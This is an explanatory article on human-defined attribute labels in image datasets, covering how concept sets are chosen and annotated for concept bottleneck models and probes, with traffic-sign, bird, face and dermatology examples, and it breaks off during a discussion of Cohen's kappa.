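# Human-defined attribute labels for image datasets: how they are chosen, who assigns them, and what they let us claim about a model

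## What is an attribute label, and what do interpretability methods use it for?

An attribute label records whether an image has some property that people have a name for, such as "red", "octagonal" or "has a striped wing". It is stored as 1 for yes or 0 for no. Usually a person supplies it, either by looking at the picture or by knowing what kind of thing the picture shows. A modern image classifier is a neural network that takes in pixel values, computes several layers of intermediate numbers called activations, and produces a score for each class it can recognise. The pixels and activations don't come with names. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how machine-learning models arrive at their outputs, use attribute labels to supply names, so they can ask, for example, whether a network that recognises stop signs contains anything that corresponds to an octagonal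 shape.

The interpretability literature mostly calls an attribute a concept. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of the field, Schwalbe (2022) defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe, and considers only those that somebody can attach to an input as a label in addition to its class. A class is one of the answers a classifier has to choose between. An image usually belongs to exactly one class but has many attributes, and many classes share each attribute. For example, stop signs, no-entry signs and fire engines are all red. Whether a word names a class or an attribute depends on the task. "Stop sign" is a class for a traffic-sign classifier, but it could reasonably be an attribute for a model that sorts street scenes into junctions and motorways.

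### One traffic sign as a list of yes-or-no answers

Kronenberger and Haselhoff (2020), in *Dependency Decomposition and a Reject Option for Explainable Models*, defined attributes for the 43 traffic sign classes in a German benchmark. They described each class by its main colour and border colour (white, red, blue, black or yellow), its shape (round, triangular, square or octagonal), any digits on it, and any of 13 symbols, such as "stop".

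Colour has five possible values here and a yes-or-no label has only two, so the usual solution is to ask one question per value: is the main colour white, is it red, and so on. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, do this for computer-generated pictures of robots and write each attribute as

$$c_k = \mathbb{I}[\text{BodyPart}_k = \text{Value}],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. For the sign, $c_{\text{red}} = \mathbb{I}[\text{main colour} = \text{red}]$. Treated this way throughout, the German list comes to 37 booleans: five for each of the two colours, four for shape, ten for digits and 13 for symbols.

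Some of these booleans exclude one another, since a plate with one main colour cannot be both red and blue, but a list of separate yes-or-no answers does not enforce this. The names can also be ambiguous. A speed-limit sign has a white face and a red border, so whether "red" is true of it depends on whether the label refers to the face or the border. Shape names have the same problem, because a plate can have other shapes printed on it. The road-sign vocabulary in *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning* (2020) separates the shape of the plate from the shapes printed on it. In the examples below, "octagonal" refers to the plate.

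A concept set is the fixed list of attributes that a dataset or explanation method uses. Once the list has an order, each image's labels can be written as a vector of zeros and ones. With a shortened concept set of six attributes, the vector for a stop sign in clear view is (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1), the first column of this table.

| Attribute | Stop sign, clear view | No-entry sign | Stop sign, snow over the lettering (image-level label) | The same snowy photograph (class-level label) |
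|---|---|---|---|---|
| main colour red | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| main colour blue | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| main colour yellow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| octagonal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| round | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| says STOP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The snowy photograph gets two different vectors because labels can be assigned in two ways. For an image-level label, an annotator looks at that photograph, sees no lettering and answers no. For a class-level label, someone records once that stop signs carry the word STOP, and the answer is applied to every photograph of a stop sign. Kronenberger and Haselhoff use class-level labels, so their 43 classes and 37 attributes require only 1,591 decisions, however many photographs the dataset holds. Image-level labels require a decision about every attribute for each photograph, and as Skirzyński and colleagues point out, a task with *m* attributes costs *m* times as much to annotate.

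*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), which set the pattern for much of the later work, uses both class-level and image-level labels. Its bird data come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, and it uses 112 yes-or-no attributes. The original annotations of single photographs were noisy, so Koh and colleagues turned them into class-level labels by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, all crows were labeled as having black wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021), which reuses the bird data, gives an example of the yes-or-no format: "wing color" became "has_wing_color_red", "has_wing_color_brown" and so on. Koh and colleagues' other dataset consists of knee x-rays, which are labeled image by image because two knees with the same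 severity of arthritis can have different clinical signs. Radiologists graded ten of these signs in each x-ray rather than marking them present or absent. Schwalbe lists further formats, such as masks that show where in the picture an attribute appears, but calls binary labels the most common.

The most common dataset in this research is CUB, a set of bird photographs. Skirzyński and colleagues counted the datasets used in 123 papers published since 2020 on the models described in the next part. CUB appears in 72 of them, and the second most common dataset, a set of animal photographs called AwA2, appears in 22.

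### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that first predicts the attributes and then computes the class from those predictions alone. Koh and colleagues write it as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the image $x$ into $k$ numbers, one for each attribute, and $f$ turns those numbers into a class. The model is called a bottleneck because the image affects the class only through the attribute predictions. Converting an ordinary network only requires resizing one layer to $k$ neurons and adding a penalty that pushes each neuron towards its attribute. For birds, Koh and colleagues used a standard image network as $g$, which they trained further on the task, and a single linear layer as $f$, which gives each species a weighted sum of the attribute scores.

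Training needs images that carry both an attribute vector $c$ and a class $y$, and it minimises two kinds of error together. For one image the quantity is

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{k} L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),\, c_j\big).$$

The left-hand term, the task loss, is large when the model gets the class wrong, and the right-hand term, the concept loss, is large when the predicted attributes disagree with the labels. For yes-or-no attributes, the concept loss is usually cross-entropy. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) write it as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled answer, averaged over the attributes. If the label for "octagonal" is 1 and the model gives that label a probability of 0.9, the attribute adds about 0.1 before averaging; at a probability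 of 0.1, it adds about 2.3.

$\lambda$ sets how much the attributes count relative to the class during training. When it is zero, the model is an ordinary classifier, and the neuron meant for "octagonal" can encode anything that helps predict the class. Koh and colleagues call training on the weighted sum "joint" and compare it with two alternatives. In sequential training, $g$ learns the attributes first, and $f$ then learns the class from $g$'s predictions. In independent training, $f$ learns the class from the true attribute labels and receives predicted attributes only at test time.

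Attribute accuracy is the share of attribute predictions that match the labels, and task accuracy is the share of images classified correctly. On birds, the joint model got about 3% of attributes wrong. It misidentified the species in 19.9% of images, compared with 17.5% for a standard network and 24.0% for the independent model. On knee x-rays, the joint and sequential models were slightly more accurate than the standard network.

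What the design buys in return is intervention: a person replaces a predicted attribute value with a corrected one, and the model recomputes the class. Suppose a bottleneck model for traffic signs has learned these scores (the numbers are invented for illustration):

- stop sign = 1 × red + 3 × octagonal + 3 × says STOP
- no entry = 1 × red + 5 × round

Given a blurry photo of a distant stop sign, a model predicts 0.95 for red, 0.10 for octagonal, 0.85 for round and 0.30 for "says STOP". From these values it computes a stop-sign score of 2.15 and a no-entry score of 5.20, so it answers "no entry". A person looks at the photo and sets octagonal to 1. This raises the stop-sign score to 4.85, which is still below the no-entry score because round is still 0.85. When the person sets round to 0, the no-entry score falls to 0.95 and the answer changes to "stop sign".

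This is why Koh and colleagues corrected related bird attributes as a group. They assumed that a person who can see the wing gives its colour in one answer, which settles all the wing-colour booleans. In the joint and sequential bird models, $f$ takes raw scores rather than probabilities, so they set the raw score to the 95th percentile of its values on the training images for a "yes" and to the 5th for a "no".

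Interventions worked well on the x-rays, where correcting two of the ten clinical signs cut the typical error in the severity grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. But in a joint model with a small $\lambda$, putting in the true values made the predictions slightly worse. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats intervention as a test as well as a repair tool. If class predictions improve as a person fills in more true attribute values, that is evidence that the model uses the attributes roughly as an expert would. A successful intervention does not show that the attribute causes the class, because it changes only a number inside the model. For example, swelling could help a model predict arthritis without causing it.

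The two-step design predates its name. Koh and colleagues trace it to 2009 work by Lampert and colleagues on animals and by Kumar and colleagues on faces. Early work often used it to recognise classes with few or no training images, since a person can describe an unfamiliar animal using attributes the model has already learned from other animals.

### Attribute probes and concept activation vectors

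Most networks in use have no bottleneck, and their developers never trained them on attributes. An attribute probe is a way of looking for an attribute in such a network afterwards. The researcher leaves the trained network as it is, picks one of its layers, and runs a set of attribute-labelled images through it. These images form the probe dataset, and they need not come from the data that trained the network. For each image the researcher records the layer's activations, a long list of numbers $z$. A small classifier, usually linear, then learns to separate the images with the attribute from those without it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, state the aim as finding weights $v$ and an offset $b$ such that

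$$z \cdot v + b > 0 \ \text{ for images with the attribute,} \qquad z \cdot v + b < 0 \ \text{ for images without it.}$$

The probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary, and $v$ is perpendicular to that boundary, pointing towards the "octagonal" side. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, named this direction the concept activation vector. Linear probes were already used to track how much information about the class each layer holds; Kim and colleagues used them for attributes chosen by the user instead of classes. (Network Dissection, from the same year, is a method for finding attributes in single neurons.) Kim and colleagues define an attribute with a set of example pictures. To study "striped", an analyst collects photographs of striped things and a second set of random photographs. Some of their experiments used as few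 as 30 images.

They then used the vector to test whether the attribute matters to a class. For each picture of a zebra, they checked whether the zebra score would rise if the picture's activations moved a tiny step in the "striped" direction. It rises if the directional derivative $\nabla h(z) \cdot v$ is positive, where $h$ computes the zebra score from the activations $z$, and $v$ is the vector. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive. If the zebra score rises for 80 pictures out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8.

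Any two sets of images will produce a vector, even sets of unrelated images. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and kept an attribute only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. The vector still varies from run to run. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) attributes this to which examples the analyst samples and to randomness in training the classifier.

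Probes are more limited than bottlenecks. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to a standard bird network, the probes got about 9% of attributes wrong, three times the rate of the bottleneck models. When a probe fails, it is also hard to tell whether the network doesn't represent the attribute or represents it in a form that no linear boundary can separate. Even a successful probe gives no clean way to change the network's representation of one attribute without affecting the others, so we can't use it to make the kind of correction shown in the stop sign example.

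If a network outputs attributes, researchers can also test whether it follows rules about them. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) searches for small image changes that make a network break the rule "red and octagonal implies stop sign".

### Where an attribute gets its meaning

These procedures represent "octagonal" as a column of zeros and ones, with a heading for human readers, and never give the network a definition of the word. A bottleneck model uses the column in its concept loss. For a probe, the column sorts the images into two groups, and a rule about octagons is then a rule about the probe's output. So when an explanation mentions "octagonal", the word refers to whatever the model or probe found that separates the images labelled 1 from those labelled 0. Debole and colleagues warn that this may not match the meaning people attach to the word,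 and the more it deviates, the less the explanation is worth.

In the German traffic sign benchmark, the stop sign is the only octagonal class and the only one that says STOP. If labels are assigned by class, the labels for "octagonal" and "says STOP" are therefore identical for every photograph, and swapping their names would not change any loss, probe or accuracy figure. Kronenberger and Haselhoff had a similar problem with the priority-road sign, the only square sign with a yellow face, where a classifier for one property could easily learn the other. They generated artificial signs with new combinations of colour, shape and symbol, including square signs in other colours, until these made up about 39% of their data.

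## How is the list of attributes chosen?

A concept set limits what an explanation can mention. If it has no attribute for an arrow's direction, a bottleneck model can't use that direction to tell "turn left" from "turn right", and a probe can't show whether a network has learned it. Researchers have drawn up concept sets from a domain's written rules, crowd workers' answers and a classifier's mistakes. Since 2023, many have instead asked a language model to write the list.

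### Rulebooks

Traffic signs are an easy case, because their designers built them from a small stock of colours, shapes and symbols. Kronenberger and Haselhoff could take the 37 attributes for their German signs directly from the design. (Schwalbe's review lists the dataset as A-GTSRB, labels the digits as letters, and gives a total of 32 attributes, although its own counts add up to 37.) Kronenberger and Haselhoff still call choosing the attributes a hard task that requires prior knowledge. They sorted the attributes by complexity, so their network predicts colours after its second layer, shapes after its third, and digits and symbols after its fourth.

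Engineers at Bosch wrote a larger vocabulary, the Road Sign Ontology, which they describe in *Accelerating Road Sign Ground Truth Construction with Knowledge Graph and Machine Learning*. It has 11 shapes for the plate, nine shapes that can be printed on it, such as arrows and circles, and 11 colours, each of which can be the foreground, background or border colour. Signs carry too many different icons to list, so the ontology only sorts them into animals, infrastructure, nature, people, vehicles and other. It stores lettering as free text, along with its type, such as a speed, a height or a place name.

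The icon categories are coarse because the ontology only needs to shorten the search when Bosch's annotators look for the right sign in a catalogue. In 50 test queries on a catalogue of 845 US signs, filtering by three to five attributes left about nine candidates on average. Plate shape and background colour alone would narrow the search much less, since 42% of the signs are white rectangles. An annotator can pick the right sign from the remaining candidates by eye, but a bottleneck model that received only these attributes would have to guess.

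A road-sign rulebook provides a finite list of attributes and specifies the value of most of them for each class, so those values can be assigned without looking at photographs. But it only covers signs that follow it. Europe, the United States and southern Africa use different conventions, ten US states have their own, and some signs on the road depart from the official templates.

### Crowds and classifier mistakes

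Real scenes don't come with a predefined list of attributes, so Patterson and Hays (2012) drew on crowd workers' descriptions to choose them for the *SUN Attribute Database*. They showed each worker two groups of scene photographs side by side and asked which properties one group had and the other lacked. From the answers they compiled 102 attributes, which cover materials, surface properties, lighting, spatial layout and what people can do in a place. They then collected labels for more than 14,000 photographs from over 700 scene categories.

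Comparing groups of photographs side by side helps workers name properties that vary, whereas a person describing a single photograph can list things that are true of nearly every photograph. The resulting list still depends on which groups the workers happened to see, so a property that distinguishes two rare categories may never come up.

*Interactively Building a Discriminative Vocabulary of Nameable Attributes* (Parikh and Grauman, 2011) describes a system that chooses which images a person compares to name new attributes. The system starts with images labeled by class and looks for classes that the current attributes do not separate well. It then finds a direction in the space of image features that separates those classes, and shows a person images that vary along it. If the person can name what changes, the system adds the name to the list. Otherwise, it tries another direction.

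Many directions that separate classes well have no name in any language, so asking a person to name each one would mostly waste their time. Parikh and Grauman therefore estimated how likely people are to have a word for a direction from its resemblance to directions that people had already named. A list built this way includes only the useful differences that people can put into words. Kronenberger and Haselhoff accept the same tradeoff with their hand-picked attributes, which people can understand but which may not be the best representation for the network.

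### Lists written by language models

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, used GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, instead of a person to produce the attributes. They gave it the name of each class and asked it to "list the most important features for recognizing something as a" member of that class. In two further prompts, they asked for things commonly seen around a member of the class and for broader categories the class belongs to. They included two examples of good answers in each prompt, ran each prompt twice, and pooled the results. They report that this worked better than taking attributes from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts.

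The pooled answers were noisy, so Oikarinen and colleagues applied five filters:

1. They deleted any phrase longer than 30 characters.
2. They deleted phrases too close to a class name, since "stop sign" would be no explanation of a stop sign. To measure closeness they turned phrases into lists of numbers with two text models and computed the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The cut-off was 0.85.
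3. They deleted near-duplicates, with a similarity above 0.9 to a phrase already in the list.
4. They deleted phrases that seemed absent from the training images. Here they used CLIP, a vision-language model (a model trained on images with text) that scores how well a phrase fits a picture. A phrase had to reach a minimum average over its five best-matching images, and the minimum varied by dataset.
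5. After training the bottleneck, they deleted attributes whose neurons did not track CLIP's scores on held-out images, with a cut-off of 0.45 that they had picked by hand.

For the bird photographs in CUB, GPT-3 was given only the "important features" prompt, and 211 attributes remained. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of everyday objects, 4,505 remained. The bird model identified the right species in 74.3% of images, compared with 76.7% for a standard network and 59.6% for an earlier kind of bottleneck model that used the expert list. The two bottleneck models also differ in how they learn the attributes, so this result does not show that GPT-3 wrote a better list than the experts.

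Later work has kept most of this method. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies it to chest x-rays, using the newer GPT-4o and a version of CLIP trained on medical images, and allows phrases of up to 50 characters. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) reuses two of the prompts with GPT-4, which first sorts the classes into broader groups so that each level gets its own list. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also queries a language model class by class, but uses a general list, not tied to any particular task, when the model has to recognise classes it was not trained on.

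The filters miss a good deal. Debole and colleagues went through the filtered bird lists of three such methods and found "loud, rasping voice" and "a loud, harsh cry" in the one from Oikarinen and colleagues, along with "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is a property of minerals. Another list included "a trackpad or mouse". A third had "adds color and life to our forests" and an entry about being named after the painter Grandma Moses. (Debole and colleagues count 370 attributes in the first of these lists, where the original paper reports 211, so they may have read a version from before the last filter.)

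None of the five filters tests whether a phrase describes something visible. The fourth comes closest, but it only checks whether CLIP gives some images a high score for the phrase. CLIP was trained on pictures and their accompanying text, and a page about a noisy bird is likely to show the bird. CLIP can therefore give photographs of the bird a high score for a phrase about its voice. The fifth filter checks agreement with CLIP, so it would repeat the mistake.

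The prompts have a different weakness because each covers only one class. GPT-3 may list the same accurate features for two similar sparrows and omit the one that distinguishes them. Parikh and Grauman's method would target that difference. The duplicate filter could make the problem worse, since "arrow pointing left" and "arrow pointing right" differ by one word and may well count as near-duplicates.

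*Rounded or Streamlined Head?* tries to keep the entries visual by having a language model first list the parts of an object and then describe how each part looks in photographs. A filter keeps the attributes for which a vision-language model's scores on images are most informative about whether the attribute fits the caption, and people check a sample by hand. For birds, GPT-5 wrote descriptions of eight parts, including "mid-gray mantle over clean white underparts" for three species of gull. This is much closer to what a birdwatcher would look for than a rasping voice. But the gull entries also include "seasonal fine brown penciling", though one photograph can't show that a marking is seasonal, and "bulky sea-gull mass", which comes close to naming the class.

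### How fine the attributes are, and whether they overlap

A speed-limit sign is white with a red border. A list could record this as "red", as "white with a red border", or as two separate facts, as the German list does. Using "red" keeps the list short but is ambiguous. The combined attribute is clear, but covering every combination of five main colours and five border colours takes 25 booleans, while separate attributes need ten. With separate attributes, every red-bordered sign also helps a model learn "border colour red", whatever the colour or shape of the rest of the sign.

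Finer attributes have fewer positive examples each, and at some point there are too few to learn from or test on. Schwalbe reports that Koh and colleagues kept a clinical sign in their knee data only if its less common value appeared in more than 5% of the x-rays. Schwalbe also describes how researchers revised Broden, a large collection of labelled objects, parts, materials and colours. They merged very similar names, dropped rare ones and removed the colours, which cut the list from 1,197 entries to 1,002. Finer attributes also make explanations longer. *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* describes birds part by part, and about 20 of its attributes are active in a typical photograph.

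Attribute lists also differ in whether several values of a property can be true at once. In Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes, the values are exclusive. Debole and colleagues describe each scene with 42 booleans: ten colours each for the floor, the wall and the object, eight sizes and four shapes. Exactly five of the 42 are true in any picture, one for each property. This rule can be used to correct predictions. When Debole and colleagues evaluated CLIP's answers, they counted only the highest-scoring value in each group as present.

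Some objects fit more than one value of an attribute. In the bird list, a wing can be both "black wing" and "white wing", which makes it "multi-colored wing" too. Overlapping values describe such a bird more faithfully than exclusive ones, but they complicate interventions. Someone who changes "white wing" from 0 to 1 on a black-winged bird should also change "multi-colored wing", but a list of separate booleans doesn't record that dependency. The traffic-sign lists avoid this problem by recording main colour and border colour separately. A plate can have only one of each, so the values stay exclusive even on a sign with two colours.

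### Properties a photograph doesn't show

The Road Sign Ontology aims to include only features that a person or a camera can see. Many other lists, whether written by people or language models, are less strict. The human-made bird list includes body size, which is hard to judge from a close-up with nothing nearby for scale. CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, includes the attributes "Young" and "Attractive". Annotators can assign these labels, but each is a judgement about the person that depends on the annotator as well as the picture.

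Birdwatchers use size to identify birds, so leaving it off the list can remove information the task needs and makes the list a less complete description of expert reasoning. If size is included, though, a model has to predict it from other things in the picture. When all the birds labelled "very small" belong to a few species, the model can get the label right by recognising those species, and its explanation will then include a size it never measured. The same problem applies to a rasping voice, which can't be measured from an image at all.

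### Whether absence gets its own label

A yes-or-no list normally records absence as a 0, but CelebA has a separate "No Beard" label alongside "Goatee", "Mustache" and "Sideburns". A 1 for "No Beard" means that somebody looked and found no beard, whereas a 0 for "Goatee" could also mean that the chin was out of view. The separate label also allows contradictions, since an annotator can answer yes to both "No Beard" and "Goatee".

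How much a model gains from a label for an absent feature depends on how it computes the class. A linear layer can handle absence without such a label, by giving "Goatee" a negative weight. Shi and colleagues set all negative attribute scores to zero before they compare an image with a class, so that explanations include only things that are present. In a model like this, an absent attribute can't directly add to the score of any class. The yield sign is a white triangle with a red border, and its lack of a printed symbol distinguishes it from many warning signs. A "no symbol" attribute would let that absence add to the yield sign's score.

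### Whether the list separates the classes

A bottleneck model can't tell apart two classes that have the same attribute vector. The table describes four German signs. The first six rows use attributes from Kronenberger and Haselhoff's list, and the last row adds one that isn't on it.

| Attribute | Turn left ahead | Turn right ahead | General caution | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| main colour blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
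| main colour white | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| border colour red | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| round | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| triangular | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| exclamation mark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *added:* arrow pointing left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the arrow attribute in the last row, both turn signs have the vector (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). Suppose a model predicts every attribute correctly, as a 0 or a 1, on 100 photographs of each sign. It must assign all 200 photographs to the same class, so it gets at most 100 right. More training can't help, and neither can a person correcting the predicted attributes, because they are already correct. With the arrow attribute, the vectors differ and the model can get all 200 right.

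The problem affects more than these two classes. The original list has 13 symbols but no arrows, so all eight round blue signs in the benchmark would share a vector. It also has no symbol for a bend or for right of way at a junction, so, read literally, it gives the yield sign the same vector as four warning signs. These overlaps come from which distinctions the attributes draw rather than how many attributes there are, since the list has 37 and six booleans would be enough to give 43 classes different vectors ($2^6 = 64$).

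Kronenberger and Haselhoff got accurate classes without a sufficient list of attributes. Their best classifier, at 98.0%, receives image features as well as attributes, so it can distinguish arrow directions without an attribute for them. The missing attributes matter more for their check on the classifier, which accepts a predicted class only if the detected attributes fit that class and no other. If two classes have the same conditions, the check must reject both.

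Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, extended the list to 43 attributes. They added 12 symbols, including arrows and bends, and dropped six colours and digits, such as 4 and 9, which appear on none of the benchmark's speed limits. They also asked how far apart the classes are, using the Hamming distance, which counts the attributes on which two vectors disagree:

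$$d(a, b) = \sum_j |a_j - b_j|.$$

In the table, general caution and yield are at distance 1 because they differ only in the exclamation mark. If a model misses the exclamation mark but gets the other attributes right, it produces the vector for a yield sign. Heidemann and colleagues found that yield was this close to most of the triangular warning signs, and pointed out that confusing them could be dangerous for an automated car.

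They fixed this by replacing "triangular" with two attributes, one for triangles that point up, as on the warning signs, and one for triangles that point down, as on the yield sign. The two signs now differ in both of these attributes as well as in the symbol, which raises the distance between them from 1 to 3. If the symbol on a warning sign is overlooked, the resulting vector is at distance 2 from yield, but only 1 from the sign's own vector and from those of most other warning signs. A classifier that picks the nearest vector may still choose the wrong warning sign, but it no longer predicts "yield".

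To test this, Heidemann and colleagues took the correct labels, flipped a small share of them at random, and classified the results with several simple methods. As the errors increased, accuracy on yield signs fell faster than on other classes when the list had one triangle attribute, but fell much less when it had two. Accuracy on the other classes hardly changed with the second attribute. The test involves no images, so a designer can run it on a list of attributes before training an image model. Some pairs of classes remained close, such as "pedestrians" and "children crossing", which still differ in a single attribute. The researchers left that pair alone because they expect confusing the two signs to do little harm.

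Main colour has mutually exclusive values, so a difference in colour always adds 2 to the distance between two signs' vectors, because one boolean switches off and another switches on. A symbol that is present in only one of the signs adds 1. Separate attributes for left and right arrows are useful for the same reason. One of them is enough to distinguish the two turn signs, but using both makes the distance 2, so a single error can't turn one sign's vector into the other's.

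Designers can also try to separate the classes by making the list very long. In *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, a bird classifier built on CLIP rises from 50.0% accuracy with one attribute per class to 67.8% with ten. But a long list can succeed without its attributes meaning anything. Shi and colleagues recount the argument: write the original classifier as $W\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ are the network's activations, and insert a layer $W_C$ that turns them into attribute scores. If there are enough scores, then even when $W_C$ consists of random numbers there is a final layer $W_F$ with

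$$W_F W_C\, \phi(x) \approx W \phi(x).$$

The random scores preserve the information in the activations, and the final layer recovers it. A model with two thousand attributes, roughly the length of the longest bird list that Debole and colleagues examined, could therefore be accurate even if every attribute name were wrong.

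## Who assigns the labels, and how far do they agree?

Once the concept set is fixed, someone has to label each image or class for every concept, and the quality of the labels depends on what that person knows and can see. Someone unfamiliar with birds can see that a wing is brown but may not know the word "rufous". A dermatologist knows what a "plaque" is but can't measure its height from a photograph.

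### Crowd workers and the bird photographs

Wah, Branson and colleagues built CUB, described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, with workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They took the species names from an online field guide, collected photographs from Flickr and showed each one to several workers to filter out unsuitable images. The 312 yes-or-no attributes come from whatbird.com, a website that helps people identify birds by appearance. They fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 possible values.

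The interface grouped the 312 attributes into 28 questions about each photograph, and workers picked the values that fitted. They rated each answer "definitely", "probably" or "guessing", and could also report that they couldn't see the part. *The Ignorant Led by the Blind* (Branson, Van Horn and colleagues, 2014) shows a worker choosing both black and white as the colour of a wing and rating the answer "definitely". *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) describes these responses as a four-point scale, from "not observable" to "definitely", that accompanies every yes-or-no label. Koh and colleagues used the visibility information when they simulated interventions but not when they trained their models.

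Branson and colleagues explain why people who don't know birds can do this work. The average person can't name a pied-billed grebe but can say what colour its head is. (Expert birdwatchers named about 93% of the CUB photographs correctly in a small test.) But the questions use a birdwatcher's vocabulary, which the workers may not share. Koh and colleagues point out that one worker may call a belly red and another rufous, a reddish brown.

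CUB has only one worker's answer to each attribute question about a photograph, so we can't tell from it how often two workers would agree. Wah and colleagues did ask five workers for the positions of 15 body parts, and took the median. They also warned that attributes and parts are more prone to error and subjectivity than species names. Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) add in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* that the original data don't record which worker gave which answer, so nobody can remove a careless worker's answers.

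Branson and colleagues show a few photographs with five answers per question, apparently from an earlier version of the collection. Workers were sure about the crown and eye colour of an ivory gull but very unsure about its legs. For a poor photograph of a whip-poor-will, a brown night bird, many answers were guesses.

Saralajew and colleagues looked for problems in the single answers. In one photograph that shows only a bird's head, the worker had also labelled the body and tail. They also compared each answer with the majority answer for the species, and about 82% matched. When they kept only the answers rated "definitely", about 55% of the total, the match rose only to 84%. The mismatch rate isn't an error rate, because males and females of a species can look different and a worker who reports the difference is right. But a high certainty rating isn't enough to make the labels consistent.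 Either people make many mistakes when they feel sure, or most of the mismatch comes from real differences between photographs.

### A labelling company and 40 face attributes

CelebA contains 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels that range from plain ones such as "Eyeglasses" to subjective ones such as "Attractive" and "Big Nose". *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (Wu, Bezold and colleagues, 2022) found only one sentence about where the labels came from, crediting "a professional labeling company". The dataset's creators didn't publish the company's instructions or any estimate of the labels' accuracy. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) makes the same criticism and adds that the documentation doesn't explain how annotators settled doubtful cases.

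This leaves out facts that a user of the labels would need. We don't know how many people judged each face, or whether they saw the whole photograph or only a crop of the face, which matters for "Wearing Necklace". The labels also have no "can't tell" option, so a face with a microphone in front of the mouth still gets a yes or a no for "Mouth Slightly Open". The "Attractive" label records the taste of people we know nothing about. "Male" is also a judgement from appearance, so *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* limits its findings to the labels and makes no claims about anyone's gender identity.

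### Dermatologists

Medical attributes need annotators who know the terms. In *SkinCon*, Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) labelled 3,886 photographs of skin disease with 48 words that dermatologists use to describe what they see, such as "scale", "ulcer" and "plaque". Two dermatologists chose the words using a standard textbook. One dermatologist with six years' experience then labelled every image, and could mark a poor picture as unusable.

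Daneshjou and colleagues wrote no detailed definitions for the task because dermatologists learn them in training. A plaque, for example, is a raised area more than 1 cm across and less than 1 cm high, while a nodule is at least 1 cm high. Shared definitions like these should prevent many disagreements about what the terms mean, but the dermatologists still have to judge size from a photograph, which Daneshjou and colleagues acknowledge is subjective.

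In the first of two checks, another dermatologist looked at 323 of the images with their existing labels displayed and marked the labels that seemed right, which were 1,056 of 1,082 (97.6%). This is a weak test because it covers only the attributes marked as present, about three per image, so it can't reveal any that the first dermatologist missed. It's also easier to accept a label already on the screen than to arrive at it alone. In the second check, two dermatologists labelled 956 images from scratch, and their answers agreed with the originals 94% of the time.

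Derm7pt, another set of skin images, uses a much shorter list. According to Daneshjou and colleagues, it has 1,011 images labelled for seven clinical criteria, all associated with melanoma. The labels can help test whether a melanoma classifier relies on the signs that doctors look for, but they can't describe most other skin diseases. Daneshjou and colleagues also note that the set lacks dark skin tones.

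### Labels from reports and from image generators

Software labelled most of CheXpert, a large set of chest X-rays, using the reports that radiologists had already written, so nobody looked at the images to label them. It extracted 14 labels and marked some of them as uncertain or unknown. This gives access to expert judgement at very low cost, but the software can only extract what the radiologist chose to write down. A radiologist may leave out a minor finding unrelated to the patient's complaint. Collins and colleagues also point out that when a label is marked uncertain, we can't tell whether the radiologist was unsure or the software couldn't interpret the sentence.

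Computer-generated images need no annotator. A program that draws a red cube on a blue floor already has the values "red" and "cube", and can save them with the picture. Collins and colleagues did something similar with UMNIST, a dataset that combines pictures of handwritten digits for a model to add up. They know which digits went into each image, so they can also add a chosen amount of uncertainty to the labels and measure its effect. Labels of this kind are free of careless mistakes, but they describe what the program was told to draw, so the cube is still labelled "red" even if another object covers it.

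### Why raw agreement can mislead

When an attribute is rare, annotators can reach high agreement by chance, even agreement close to the 94% for SkinCon. If two annotators independently say yes to 5% of images at random, both say yes to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the images and both say no to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. They agree on 90.5% of the images, although their labels carry no information.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of images on which two annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes, then

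$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

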